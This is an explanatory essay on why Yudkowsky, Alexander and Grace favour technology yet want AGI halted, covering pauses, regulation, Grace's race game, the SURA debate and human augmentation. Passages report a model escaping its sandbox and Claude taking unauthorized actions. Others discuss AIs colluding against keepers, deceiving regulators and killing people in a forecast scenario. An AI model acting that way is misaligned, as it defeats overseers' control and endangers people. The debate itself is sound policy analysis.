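# Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander and Katja Grace: for technological progress, against building AGI now

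## Who are these writers, and why do they make an exception of AGI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander and Katja Grace write about the risks of artificial intelligence in and around LessWrong, an internet forum devoted to reasoning and AI. They think well of most new technology, but they want the world to slow or stop the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. They mainly fear its successor, superintelligence, which means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has a dependable method of alignment, which means making such an AI reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend.

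These writers object to AGI because it may not stay at the human level for long. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject that Yudkowsky helped write, argues that machines have usually surpassed people soon after matching them. In the board game Go, for example, AI went in about a year from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

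Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years. Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* and earlier wrote *Slate Star Codex*. Grace runs AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about their field. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that more than half of the 1,580 researchers in her 2024 survey saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

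The three disagree on the odds. Yudkowsky expects extinction if superintelligence is built with present methods. Alexander has published estimates from one in five to one in three, which the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) cites in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* Grace (2022) wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that about half of the researchers she had surveyed were more pessimistic than she was, at a time when their median answer was 5 to 10%. She was also the most tentative about policy, calling her support for slowing AI in the near term a guess.

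Their enthusiasm for other technologies varies too. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague and co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answer the question *Are you anti-technology?* on the book's website by listing things they publicly champion: nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), human challenge trials (deliberately infecting volunteers to test a vaccine or drug) and human intelligence augmentation (raising cognitive ability by biological or technical means). Alexander has long complained that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is too slow. In a 2021 essay on aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug the agency had just approved on weak evidence, he worried that people would use the affair to argue for making the FDA even stricter, when in his view its usual fault is delay.

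Grace has written much less in praise of growth, so the pro-technology label fits her less well. She does mention that from the 1970s to the 2000s the FDA barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. But she cites the ban as evidence that societies can hold back a valuable technology, whereas Yudkowsky or Alexander would bring it up to complain about it.

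### Yudkowsky's upbringing and his first doubt

Yudkowsky was raised to favour technology, and his concern about AI did not grow out of a general suspicion of machines. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls that his father used to say that if the present system had existed a century earlier, it would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to writers of the 1960s and 1970s who expected resources to run out and famine to follow. He came away believing that scientists and engineers had made nearly everything good about modern life, despite opposition from people who had once objected to smallpox vaccination and to anaesthetics in childbirth. He especially scorned people who took a middle position and said that technology has risks as well as benefits, and he asks rhetorically whether humanity would have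 done better with a committee to oversee the use of fire.

Yudkowsky supported this with numbers from the argument over drug approval. Defenders of the FDA point to thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects. Companies sold it in 50 countries, and some 10,000 children worldwide were born malformed, but only 17 of them in the United States, where the FDA had not approved the drug at the time. *Raised in Technophilia* cites an estimate that the FDA's longer process prevents 5,000 casualties a year by screening out harmful drugs but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. The estimate is second-hand and its range is wide, but even the low end is four times the number of casualties prevented. It also leaves out drugs that companies never developed because approval would have cost too much. Regulators err toward delay because the deaths it causes are, as Yudkowsky puts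 it, silent, while deaths from haste are visible.

Yudkowsky's optimism first weakened in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about molecular nanotechnology, the then-hypothetical building of materials and machines atom by atom. Some of his fellow enthusiasts said that defence against hostile nanomachines would be easy, and talked of unassailable walls of diamond-like material. Yudkowsky replied that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, that attack had beaten defence since 1945, and that people could not yet secure ordinary computer networks, where they can observe and control every bit. While winning this argument, he noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life on Earth was at stake. Until then he had thought that individual people might die on the way to the future, but that the future itself could not be lost. By January 1999, in the mailing-list thread *Re: Major Technologies*,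 he was predicting that naive researchers would publish the methods and somebody would turn the Earth into "grey goo", a mass of self-copying machines.

Oddly, he responded to the discovery by deciding that humanity should build AI at full speed, to have it before nanotechnology arrived. That had been his plan all along, and he now had a new reason for it. He later counted this as a serious error of reasoning, because he had changed a belief about the survival of the species but almost nothing that he had built on the old one. AGI was also never the only technology he could see as an exception to the rule that technology is good, since he had already made an exception of nanotechnology for the same reason.

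### Why AGI is different

Yudkowsky and Soares give that reason in *Are you anti-technology?* as scope. They think a person may gamble with their own life, and an inventor may gamble with the lives of customers who volunteer and understand the dangers. They are more permissive here than most governments, since they would leave even a "mad invention" to those who choose it. They consider gambling with the lives of bystanders worse, but they do not rule it out, since they think the world was better off for London's industrialization, though the coal smoke gave many people lung cancer. They treat gambling with the entire human species as a different kind of act.

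As the coal example shows, Yudkowsky and Soares draw the line at harm from which nobody is left to recover. Coal killed some Londoners, but the survivors and their descendants grew rich, learned what the smoke was doing and cleaned it up. Many people would instead draw the line at harm to those who never consented, and London's factories had already done that kind of harm.

Scope alone does not justify the exception, though. People can imagine almost any powerful technology ending the world, and banning every such technology would forbid much that these writers want. The odds also have to be bad, and two further claims are meant to show that they are. The first is that there is no second try. In his 2023 op-ed for TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that people ordinarily solve hard engineering problems by failing, learning and trying again, but that a failure with a superintelligence would leave no one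 to learn from it. The second is that the field is immature. Researchers do not understand what goes on inside the systems they train, and Yudkowsky wrote that if AI developers had to meet even the standards of rigour that apply to a bridge for a few thousand cars, the whole field would shut down the next day.

This also explains how the man who counts the silent deaths caused by drug regulation can ask for a halt to AI. A bad drug does limited harm before someone withdraws it. If AGI has a one in five chance of killing everyone, which is Alexander's lower figure, the expected loss is 1.6 billion of the roughly 8 billion people alive. Drug delays, at the upper estimate of 120,000 casualties a year, would take more than 13,000 years to match that. This comparison overstates the case for caution, since AGI might save far more lives than the drugs the FDA delays. Roughly 60 million people die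 each year from all causes. If a safe AGI would prevent every one of those deaths, and only people now alive count, then waiting about 27 years would lose as many lives as the expected loss from building AGI now. Few readers would expect that much of AGI, but the case for the exception still depends on how large the risk is, how much a delay would reduce it, and how much good AGI would otherwise bring, as well as on how bad extinction would be.

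Grace thinks that calling opponents of AGI Luddites confuses technology with progress. Some technologies are better than others, and a good pro-technology vision should include the excellent ones and leave out the terrible ones. If AGI is likely to destroy the world, it is about as bad as a technology can be, and leaving it out of one's utopia is no more Luddite than leaving out radioactive toothpaste. In a footnote, she wonders whether the real Luddites were wrong to resist machines that they, too, thought were the opposite of progress. Her position is consistent, but somebody who thinks AGI will probably be wonderful will find the toothpaste comparison irrelevant, because they don't accept that AGI is likely to destroy the world.

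### The *Time* op-ed

Yudkowsky's op-ed appeared on 29 March 2023, in response to an open letter that called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He thought a six-month pause was better than none and respected the signatories, but he did not sign because he believed the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. The field had taken more than sixty years to reach the AI of 2023, he wrote, and making superintelligence safe, in the minimal sense that it does not kill everyone, could easily take half as long. OpenAI planned to have a future AI do the alignment work, and DeepMind, he said, had no plan.

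He asked instead for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Governments should shut down all the large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which companies train their most powerful models. They should cap the computing power anyone may use to train a system, and lower the cap over the years as better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. They should track every GPU sold and immediately make international agreements to keep the banned training from moving abroad. If a country outside the agreement were building a cluster, he wrote, the others should fear a shooting war less than a violation of the moratorium, and should be willing to destroy the data center by airstrike. He also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that the allied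 nuclear powers would accept some risk of one to stop large training runs.

In the op-ed, he allowed one possible exemption, which connects to his older enthusiasms. Given a free hand, he might permit narrow AI, built for a limited purpose and trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, so long as its makers did not train it on text from the internet or take it to the level where it starts to talk or plan. He would drop the exemption immediately if it complicated the ban even slightly, so he values it much less than the ban itself.

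Many readers took the passage on airstrikes as a call for nuclear attack. Yudkowsky denied this in notes added on 30 and 31 March. He said he meant conventional strikes on a rogue data center, carried out even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and that the taboo on using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him. He granted that most treaties bind only those who sign them, which would make a strike on a non-signatory extraordinary, but he cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He insisted that all law ultimately rests on force, and that it is more honest to say what enforcement could require. This was a large change for a man raised to dread regulators. He expected governments to refuse his proposal and everyone to die.

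### A single dial of progress

Some who share the love of technology accept that AGI could be dangerous but still reject the exception, because they doubt that one is politically possible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries about extinction himself, described their view in 2023 as the belief in a single dial. In this view, countless small decisions about permits, bans, reviews and lawsuits add up to one setting for the whole of society, which determines how freely people can build houses, generate power, develop drugs and do revolutionary science. At a lower setting people do less of all of it, more safely, but nobody can lower the dial for AI alone. Believers think that even a sound warning about AI makes the public and its officials more likely to block reactors and apartment buildings. They expect harm within AI too, because they think the rules that actually pass will protect established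 firms and restrict everyday uses without reducing the real danger.

Mowshowitz arrived at this picture while trying to explain why the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen, both of whom he considers highly intelligent and well-meaning, had published replies to the fear of extinction whose arguments seemed to him bizarrely poor. He guessed that they were not trying to get the details right. If public debate cannot handle nuance, what matters about a statement is which way it pushes the dial, and its accuracy hardly matters. He also suggested that supporters of progress see AI as their last best hope because they have been losing on housing, energy and much else. The economist Robin Hanson goes further and would turn the dial as high as it goes. He expects machines to replace biological humans and accepts this because he considers the machines our descendants. Evidence about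 risk would not settle that disagreement, because it is about values.

Mowshowitz calls the model incomplete but grants that a dial of this sort somewhat exists. His test case is Covid, when one camp wanted more restrictions, the other wanted fewer, and hardly anyone weighed each measure separately. Yet the people who insisted on details did win some points. Over time the rules came to distinguish outdoors from indoors, and officials worried less about surfaces. So there seem to be several dials, each hard to turn and strongly tied to the others. Mowshowitz himself would turn the general dial up even with AI attached to it, because he thinks a richer and less desperate society would make better decisions about AI too. He also proposed a trade in which those who fear extinction would campaign harder for housing, energy and medicine, and believers in the dial would stop giving bad arguments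 about AI. Given Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger, the dial doesn't give him a reason to object to stopping AGI. If AGI would kill everyone, a policy that stops it is better even if it also prevents some houses and reactors from being built.

### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, objects more directly that the danger is mostly imaginary. His 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, which expresses doubts about AI catastrophe, also defends reason, science and progress, so he is hard to dismiss as an enemy of that cause. In remarks that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people in this field start from a couple of assumptions and reason abstractly, adding one dubious assumption after another, without grounding their reasoning in evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology or the history of technology.

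On 20 September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's posts on social media, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined, saying that such debates are a spectator sport and reward the clever put-down. He praised Alexander warmly but stood by his opinion that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, starting with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. His leading argument concerned the word *intelligence*. He wrote that people who fear superintelligence imagine a single quantity of power that rises from animals to dull humans to smart humans to an omniscient machine. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

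In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October that he needs no such theory. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the plain sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human beings. Progress will level off somewhere, but he says nobody has a good argument that this will happen just short of human intelligence. On whether intelligence is a single quantity, he notes that psychologists find human mental abilities are correlated, a pattern they call *g*, and cites studies that find something similar in rats, in primates and across animal species. The pattern also appears in AI models, where those that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in either.

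He then went through Pinker's record. In 2022 the two had argued about whether larger models would stop making silly mistakes like those of GPT-3, which could not reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander said they would, and Pinker answered "Perhaps, though I doubt it". GPT-4 could do the sum, and an internal OpenAI model slightly more advanced than GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In 2023 Pinker doubted that the technology would improve exponentially, which also looks mistaken now.

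Alexander has won the argument about capability. Pinker hedged in 2022 by adding that even a model free of blunders would not show that AGI was near, but that is much harder to maintain about a machine that settles open problems in mathematics. To be dangerous, an AI would have to be better than its opponents, not omniscient. The need to run experiments would slow it down without making it safe.

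Pinker has a stronger case on motives and numbers. Nobody can infer what a system will want from its greater ability alone, and whether intelligence brings a desire for power is the first question Shermer (2026) lists in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, the page for his podcast interview with Pinker. Pinker calls estimates like Alexander's "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins (2026) singles out in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire on the exchange. The phrase fairly describes any estimate that isn't based on a record of past cases, including one close to zero. Someone who has only such estimates may still prefer not to risk human survival by relying on the optimistic one.

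In his long answer of 23 November, Pinker criticized *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI cures most diseases and abolishes poverty, then finds people in its way and kills them with biological weapons. Pinker pointed out that Alexander and his co-authors had named 2027 as their single most likely year, and that 2027 was about six weeks away. He acknowledged that their median dates were later. The killing in the story happens in mid-2030, so it is too early to check that part.

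Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause and objects only to campaigns that concentrate on getting companies to stop unilaterally. Robbins, writing in the voice of Ayn Rand, made Alexander sound milder than this by telling both men that they agreed the machine was dangerous, wanted it regulated and did not want it banned, and so disagreed only about its nature.

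Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a sharper version of the complaint about evidence against Yudkowsky. They object that he and Soares argue from parables and an analogy with evolution, and make no prediction about present systems that could turn out false. They also deny that there is only one try, because AI will pass through a long middle range in which it can resist some human control but cannot take over, and developers can find and repair its faults there, as they did with cars and planes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with another parable, in which people who raise dragons as slaves gain little from the dragons growing up slowly, since the grown dragons will look at one another, nod, and roast their keepers. The parable illustrates well how a fault might stay hidden until repair was impossible, but it does not provide the evidence the three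 critics had asked for that AI has such a fault.

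## Can one technology be held back while the others advance?

As late as 2022, Alexander and Yudkowsky were both skeptical of trying to slow AI down. That August, Alexander published *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* on Astral Codex Ten in response to readers who kept asking why people who feared AI did not treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. He answered that people worried about superintelligence had helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most damage to those whose leaders could be shamed. The lead would pass to firms such as Facebook, whose chief executive had called warnings of extinction irresponsible. Alexander described the choice as superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. He made up those dates, and he acknowledged that a gap of thirty years might give researchers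 time to solve the problem.

He also thought safety advocates could lose their alliance with the AI companies, which paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models. AI researchers might come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He was more open to regulation, and said he would set aside his libertarian objections to accept a rule that let only three big companies research AGI, very slowly. But American rules do not bind China, and an agreement with China sounded really hard to him. When policy experts asked whether it was harder than aligning a superintelligence, he conceded that they had a point.

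In two 2022 essays that Grace quotes, Yudkowsky argued that restraint by some labs would only delay disaster. If DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, he said, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Because chips were everywhere and published algorithms kept improving, he expected five more organizations to be able to end the world two years after the first could. He made an exception for a complete worldwide halt to progress in hardware and software. In March 2023, three months after Grace published her reply, he called for something close to that in *Time*. His view of the problem had hardly changed, but he was now willing to demand the one remedy he thought could work.

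### Valuable technologies that societies held back

In December 2022, Grace replied that people were applying a double standard. They had spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superhuman machine, but dismissed persuading others not to build a dangerous one as hopeless. She also thought that even Yudkowsky's year or two of delay was worth having. A year's delay gives humanity eight billion person-years in which somebody might make progress on safety, relations between governments might improve, or the public might change its mind as fast as it did about Covid in February 2020.

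Grace's main evidence is a list of technologies that would make money or save lives, but that societies have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics. It includes strep A vaccine trials, nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population. Early researchers on recombinant DNA organized a moratorium on their own work, followed by guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. Human cloning and human genetic modification are the most telling examples, because they could make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues them, even without an explicit agreement to hold back. China imprisoned a scientist there who edited the genes of babies.

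Financial incentives are also weaker than people suppose, even for technologies nobody objects to. Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria. Bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

Grace argues that AGI could be stopped without a treaty among all the world's governments, which many people assume is necessary. She points out that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand because hardly anyone wants to eat it. If people understood that building AGI would probably kill them, most would need no other reason to refrain. She adds that almost nobody wears Victorian dress in the street because it would look odd, even though many find it prettier than modern clothes. People also enforce rules about offensive speech on one another, partly for fear of being shamed themselves. Such social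 pressure could hold back AI research even by people who don't accept the extinction argument.

The sand example, like Grace's radioactive toothpaste, will persuade only people who already think AGI is likely to be a disaster. In many of her other precedents, the restraint was incomplete. American resistance to nuclear power did not stop France from getting most of its electricity from reactors. That is harmless if the fear is of an accident nearby, but a single country that built AGI could undo everyone else's restraint. Human gene editing is a closer match, since rival countries have all held back, but an edited baby would take twenty years to give its country any advantage, while a new AI model can earn money within weeks.

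Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent for rivals who fear each other, but people draw opposite conclusions from that history. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Alexander's 2023 review of a debate among people who all thought AI dangerous, describes Gerald Monroe arguing that the history proves a pause impossible, because many countries did build the bomb. David Manheim replied that more would have built it without international cooperation, and he also cited the bans on human cloning and ozone-depleting chemicals. Manheim's evidence is less reassuring for AGI, because the world has survived nine nuclear powers but, in Yudkowsky's view, would not survive one superintelligence.

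### Blunt regulators

Yudkowsky and Alexander believe in progress, so they see much of Grace's list as mistakes. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander wrote that regulation usually prevents bad things but predictably prevents good things along with them. He said the United States has had no major nuclear accident since it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, because the commission let nobody build a nuclear plant until 2023. This is an exaggeration, since a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979 and plants already under construction kept opening into the 1990s. His other examples were American medicines, which are safe and fairly effective but subject to delays he has long complained about, and San Francisco, which has no epidemic of bad new houses because its officials approve almost no houses at all. The pattern is real, and he expected AI regulators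 to follow it and keep AI safe by greatly slowing or stopping its progress. He thought this should depress anyone who expects nothing worse from AI than more spam, but that people who fear for the world should perhaps accept it.

Grace accepts it with less regret. She argues that obstructing a technology takes no discernment, since there are many more ways for a thing to work badly than to work well, and ignorant regulators slow things down every day without meaning to. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) still calls the stakes of overregulating AI minuscule compared with those of underregulating it.

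History suggests that crude restrictions on AI would not spread far into other industries. The American computer industry boomed during the decades when the country nearly stopped building reactors, and companies near San Francisco built much of the modern internet while the city blocked new houses. This is evidence against the strong claim that a society can only speed up or slow down all technologies together. Within an industry, though, blunt rules restrict good and bad products alike, and an agency as cautious as the FDA might delay an AI that designs medicines for as long as one that could take over the world.

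Participants in the 2023 debate hoped to limit the damage by basing regulation on model size. Governments would ban models above some threshold, such as the computing power used to train GPT-4, which an inspector can measure without understanding how an AI thinks. They would enforce the ban by monitoring advanced chips and refusing to export them to countries outside the agreement. Smaller models would remain legal or need a regulator's review. Existing products could also stay in use. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue from March 2026, the supporter of a pause explains that America and China would slow the training of new AIs and keep running the ones people already use. The opponent replies, as he does to every argument, that China would race ahead while America paused.

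A limit on size would affect more computers over time. Chips and training methods both improve, so a computer too weak to train a dangerous model now will be strong enough later. Alexander imagines regulators restricting supercomputers, then laptops, then the machines of 1990, and finally punch cards. He doubts that even a public willing to ban AI would let anyone take its gaming computers. Over some decades, a rule that at first affects a few huge data centers would become a rule about computing in general, which most other technologies now depend on. For this reason, blunt obstruction suits a short pause much better than a long one.

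### The race as a game

People often dismiss restraint by saying that AGI is an arms race, in which each side does better by building whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither built. Grace checked this with a small game between two sides. Building costs 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. If anyone builds, there is also a probability *p* of a catastrophe that costs both sides 10. On average, one side can then expect:

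| | The other side builds | The other side abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **It builds** | −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p* |
| **It abstains** | −10 | 0 |

A lone builder, for example, gives up 1 to build, then gains 10 if the world survives and loses 10 if it doesn't, for an average of 9 − 20*p*. With no risk of catastrophe, building is always better and the game is an ordinary arms race. Otherwise, building is better only while *p* is below 45% if the other side abstains, or below 90% if the other side builds. Between 45% and 90%, each side should copy the other. Grace works through the case of 50%, in which a lone builder expects to lose 1 and two builders expect to lose 6 each. Both do best if neither builds, and neither has reason to cheat as long as it trusts the other to abstain.

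As Grace acknowledges, these numbers are made up, and extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of building. If extinction is a loss of 100, a lone builder expects 9 − 110*p*, so building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%. The 90% threshold stays the same because, once the other side is building, a catastrophe would be equally bad for both sides whether or not the second side joined in. Joining therefore makes a difference only if the world survives, in which case it avoids a loss of 10 for a building cost of 1.

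If extinction counts as a loss of 100 in the game, a side's best choice depends on how likely it thinks AI is to cause extinction. Yudkowsky is close to certain of disaster, so he should abstain even if everybody else is building. Alexander's range of one in five to one in three falls in the middle, where a side should stop if its rival stops and race if its rival races. One powerful actor who puts the risk at 2% is enough to start a race, because that actor will build regardless and everyone in the middle then has a reason to follow.

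Grace also made a spreadsheet in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, AGI built without safety work has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of permanently locking in mediocre values. The rival puts all its effort into speed and would make slightly worse use of winning. Moving from no safety work to full safety work cuts one's own chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. Even so, the best choice in the model is to put everything into safety, because half of that work also benefits the rival, and it is better for the rival to win with some safety than to win oneself with none. If risk falls in proportion to safety work, the chance of doom drops from 7% to 3.5%. This result depends on the rival using the shared safety work, since otherwise giving up speed would only let the rival win.

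The simple game also assumes that the danger is the same whether one side builds or both do. If each project carried a separate 10% risk, two would carry 19%. If extinction counts as a loss of 100, a side that joined the race would then expect to lose 20, against 19 for staying out, so building because the other side does can stop making sense at a risk far below 90%. The game also leaves out secret projects and the discoveries about safety that a delay might bring. Finally, it treats each side as a single person who suffers all of its losses, but a company's managers collect the profits of building and share the losses from extinction with everyone else.

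### Should one company stop first?

*Pause For Thought* described several kinds of pause. A simple pause lasts for a fixed time, such as six months, and the organizers could find nobody to defend it. Hardware would keep improving during the pause, so AI might leap forward afterward. A regulatory pause lasts until governments have an agency able to vet new models. Supporters of a total stop think a deceptive AI would fool any such agency. A surgical pause comes just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have the most advanced models to study, and lasts slightly less than the leader's head start. If the West were two years ahead of China, it would pause for just under two years. Some participants, including Nora Belrose, wanted no pause. Belrose expected research to move to secret labs and to countries that care less about safety.

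Alexander noted that a single leading lab could carry out a surgical pause alone, if it knew how near the danger was and how far behind its rivals were. By the summer of 2026, companies had begun pausing some work without waiting for one another. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Two weeks later, Anthropic paused some training because its model Claude had taken unauthorized actions (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

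Some campaigners wanted much more than this, and in the autumn Alexander wrote "Against SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") to oppose them. In the definition Mowshowitz quotes, SURA holds that a company that takes the danger seriously must stop regardless of what its rivals do, and that its worried employees should quit, even those who work on alignment. Likewise, a country persuaded of the danger should restrict AI even if China races on. Alexander still supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it probably won't happen, so he also wants to preserve a Plan C. In that plan, the companies that care about alignment stay ahead, pause together when AI is about to become really dangerous, use their lead to make one system safe, and release it just before less careful companies catch up. Plan C is much like the surgical pause of 2023. Alexander objects that SURA would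 take the most careful companies out of the lead, the same complaint he made in 2022 about shaming.

Mowshowitz agreed that a global pause may well fail and that humanity's survival could then depend on something like Plan C. He considered this Alexander's strongest point. But he thought anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He expected that extreme forms of SURA could do harm, but that reasonable ones would probably improve the odds even under Plan C. He also thought the practical differences between the two camps were smaller than they looked.

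The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objected that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company stops training more capable models on terms that suit its own organization, moves staff to alignment and products, and starts again if nobody follows. Alexander might prefer that companies promise to pause if others do. Irving doubts that such promises are easier to get, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' actions, which companies seldom do. His proposal fits the middle range of Grace's game well, since a side that stops first, and resumes if the other doesn't stop, gives the other a chance to follow.

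Vitalik Buterin (2026), a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum who counts Alexander among his heroes, made a moral objection in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He quoted an old essay in which Alexander had praised logical debate as a weapon that works better for people who are right. Racing to build a powerful AI, he argued, works equally well for anyone. Buterin thought that Plan C, despite its careful tone, is in practice the same as the plan of an American nationalist who wants his side to win, because under both the good people must build it first.

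Alexander answered that he wanted a mutual pause, and failing that a pause among the most careful companies. He accepted that the companies might not agree to one, but had never thought the next step would then be to press the better side to surrender. He wrote that he hates war but would not ask Ukraine to lay down its arms, just as he would not ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Ben Pace (2026) quotes this answer in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* and offers other comparisons. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

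Pace's comparison fits better. By Alexander's own estimate, winning the AI race might carry a one in five chance of killing everyone in the world, while a Ukrainian victory would carry no such risk for Ukraine. Plan C makes sense only if a careful company is much less likely than a careless one to lose control of what it builds. Grace was sceptical of this in 2022. She suspected that people's good intentions matter very little if they switch on a dangerous machine anyway, though she said she would still pay a lot to be in the room.

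Anthropic has since tried a small unilateral pause. On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to guard its weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy it. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Unless rivals wait as well, a delay of that length would halve a three-month lead.

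## Could smarter humans take the place of AGI?

Yudkowsky wants people to use a halt to AI development to make some humans much more intelligent. Those humans could then work out how to build an AI safely. He has summed this up as "back off and augment". He doesn't think more time alone would let today's researchers succeed, whether they experimented on weak AI systems or tried to devise a clever theory on paper.

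Yudkowsky described the idea in a podcast interview the day after his 2023 op-ed appeared. He said that nobody would solve alignment in a few years and that a sane planet would shut AI down and work on human intelligence instead, which is why the op-ed had proposed an exemption for AI for biology. He then counted augmentation as one of several long shots. Another was to put people in brain scanners and flash a light whenever they began to rationalize, so that they learned to do it less. Faggella's January 2025 interview with him, *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, was devoted to augmentation. Yudkowsky and Soares later set out the argument in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They call augmentation the most promising of several routes that avoid AI, but say it is very uncertain to work, and they are happy to campaign for a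 shutdown alongside people who reject it.

### Why people and not machines?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment probably has a solution, but that present researchers could not tell a real solution from one that only looks right. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were learning to turn lead into gold. Scientists normally discover such mistakes through failure, though slowly, because they cling to their theories, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second try with superintelligence.

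Many AI researchers also doubt that they can solve the problem, and hope that AI will solve it for them. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem the best human researchers can't would be smart enough to be dangerous. They add that nobody could train it for the task or check its answer, because there are no known correct answers to compare it with.

The remaining option is smarter people. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, decades before satellite clocks made its effects obvious. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice their own biases and correct for them, until the plans they expected to work did work. Such people would also start with human motives, because their brains would have the same basic structure and emotions as everyone else's. They would need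 to design a superintelligence that had the right goals from the start, so they would not have to outwit it.

Some readers on LessWrong complained that this is OpenAI's plan with people substituted for AI, since both leave the hard part to a smarter successor. The substitution matters, because a person's good will is much easier to presume than a machine's. But the argument also depends on greater intelligence curing overconfidence, which seems doubtful given that Isaac Newton, who was about as intelligent as anyone has ever been, spent decades on alchemy. Human motives don't guarantee restraint either. Von Neumann helped design the atomic bomb and reportedly favoured a preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union.

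AI's mathematical work in 2026 also weakens the case against using machines. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which the best human specialists had failed to do, without taking over the world, so an AI can be capable enough to solve a very hard problem without being lethal. Checking an AI's work on alignment is still difficult. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language and have a program verify every step, so it doesn't matter whether the author is honest. Nobody can yet check a proposal for aligning a superintelligence this way, because nobody has stated precisely what it would have to prove. Ordinary people couldn't check an augmented researcher's solution either, and would have to trust that person's judgement. If researchers can turn parts of alignment into mathematics, they could give those parts to AI now instead of waiting for smarter humans.

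### Seven standard deviations

Yudkowsky and Soares do not put a number on how much smarter people would have to be. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who turned to genetics after working on alignment and posts as tsvibt, does so in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He wants many people seven standard deviations above the mean, which about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. IQ has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the target is an IQ of 205. Only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so probably none of them reached it, and no test could confirm it if one had. The number is best read as a measure of how hard he thinks the problem is. In January 2026, in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA is human intelligence amplification), he counted a gain of just 30 or 50 IQ points as strong amplification.

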